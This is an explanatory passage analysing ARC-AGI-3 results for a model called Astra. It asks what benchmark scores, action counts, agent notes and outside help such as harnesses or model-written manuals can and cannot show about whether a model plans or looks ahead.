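The effect of each part of the harness is harder to determine because OpenAI reports a single figure for both settings together. If "none" really turns hidden reasoning off, the software would have no reasoning to preserve, so Astra's rise from 35.2% to 96.7% at that setting would have to come from how the adapter manages the rest of the conversation. ARC Prize also has a case for keeping the Standard harness, because it supplies all the information needed to solve each game and the organisers think a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

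### Why the score doesn't identify lookahead

ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that change the state of the game. A model might compare dozens of possible futures before it acts, or it might recognise a familiar kind of game and apply a routine. If both approaches take twelve actions, they get the same score.

A low action count does rule out some explanations. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, which it can't have done by trying moves at random in the game. ARC Prize found that once a model works out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected even successful models to need far more exploration than people.

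A high score can also come from knowledge that someone else supplied. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% on the public games for a harness that the organisers filled with as much human knowledge as they could. In an earlier test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a known environment with a hand-made harness and 0% in an unfamiliar environment.

Another model can also supply the knowledge. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a system in which agents leave manuals for one another. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 by itself and 96.42 with manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. The test comes from a company promoting its own software and uses only public games. Even so, it shows that a score alone can't establish whether a model found the method itself, since with the manuals Gemini could follow one that another model had found.

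Training on similar games could have a comparable effect without any notes. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and hasn't explained the model's large gain on that benchmark. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on games of the same type, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

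Astra's notes are more direct evidence of how it played. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and sequences of upcoming actions, in a shorthand it made up for each game. These sequences show that the model had settled on later actions in advance, but not that it had compared them with alternatives, since a solver following goal recursion could write the same kind of list.

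In a separate test, Astra could also run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go, then checked its predictions against what happened. The programs may well have compared alternative routes, in which case the software did part of the planning. As in the dispute over tools for River Crossing, the result is evidence about the model and its programs together.

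Researchers could test the notes by changing a rule recorded in them so that the planned route would fail. A model that chooses actions for their consequences should then look for another route, while one that only executes its plan would continue until the game stopped it.

### What different results could establish

ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Other puzzle results need the same care, since they can support some claims about reasoning but not others.

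| Result | Claim it could support | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on a long standard puzzle | The model can't reliably execute that many steps under those conditions | It has no method, or can't plan |
| Success on a long standard puzzle | The model can recall the solution or execute a procedure | It found the procedure, or looked ahead |
| Failure on short, unfamiliar puzzles with accurate records and enough tokens | The model is poor at finding methods for puzzles of that kind | It can't reason about anything |
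| Success on many unfamiliar games without outside help | The model can infer rules and goals and act on them | It compares future positions, or will do as well on open-ended work |
| A choice of route that changes when researchers alter its consequences | The model plans on problems of that kind | It plans on the standard Tower of Hanoi |
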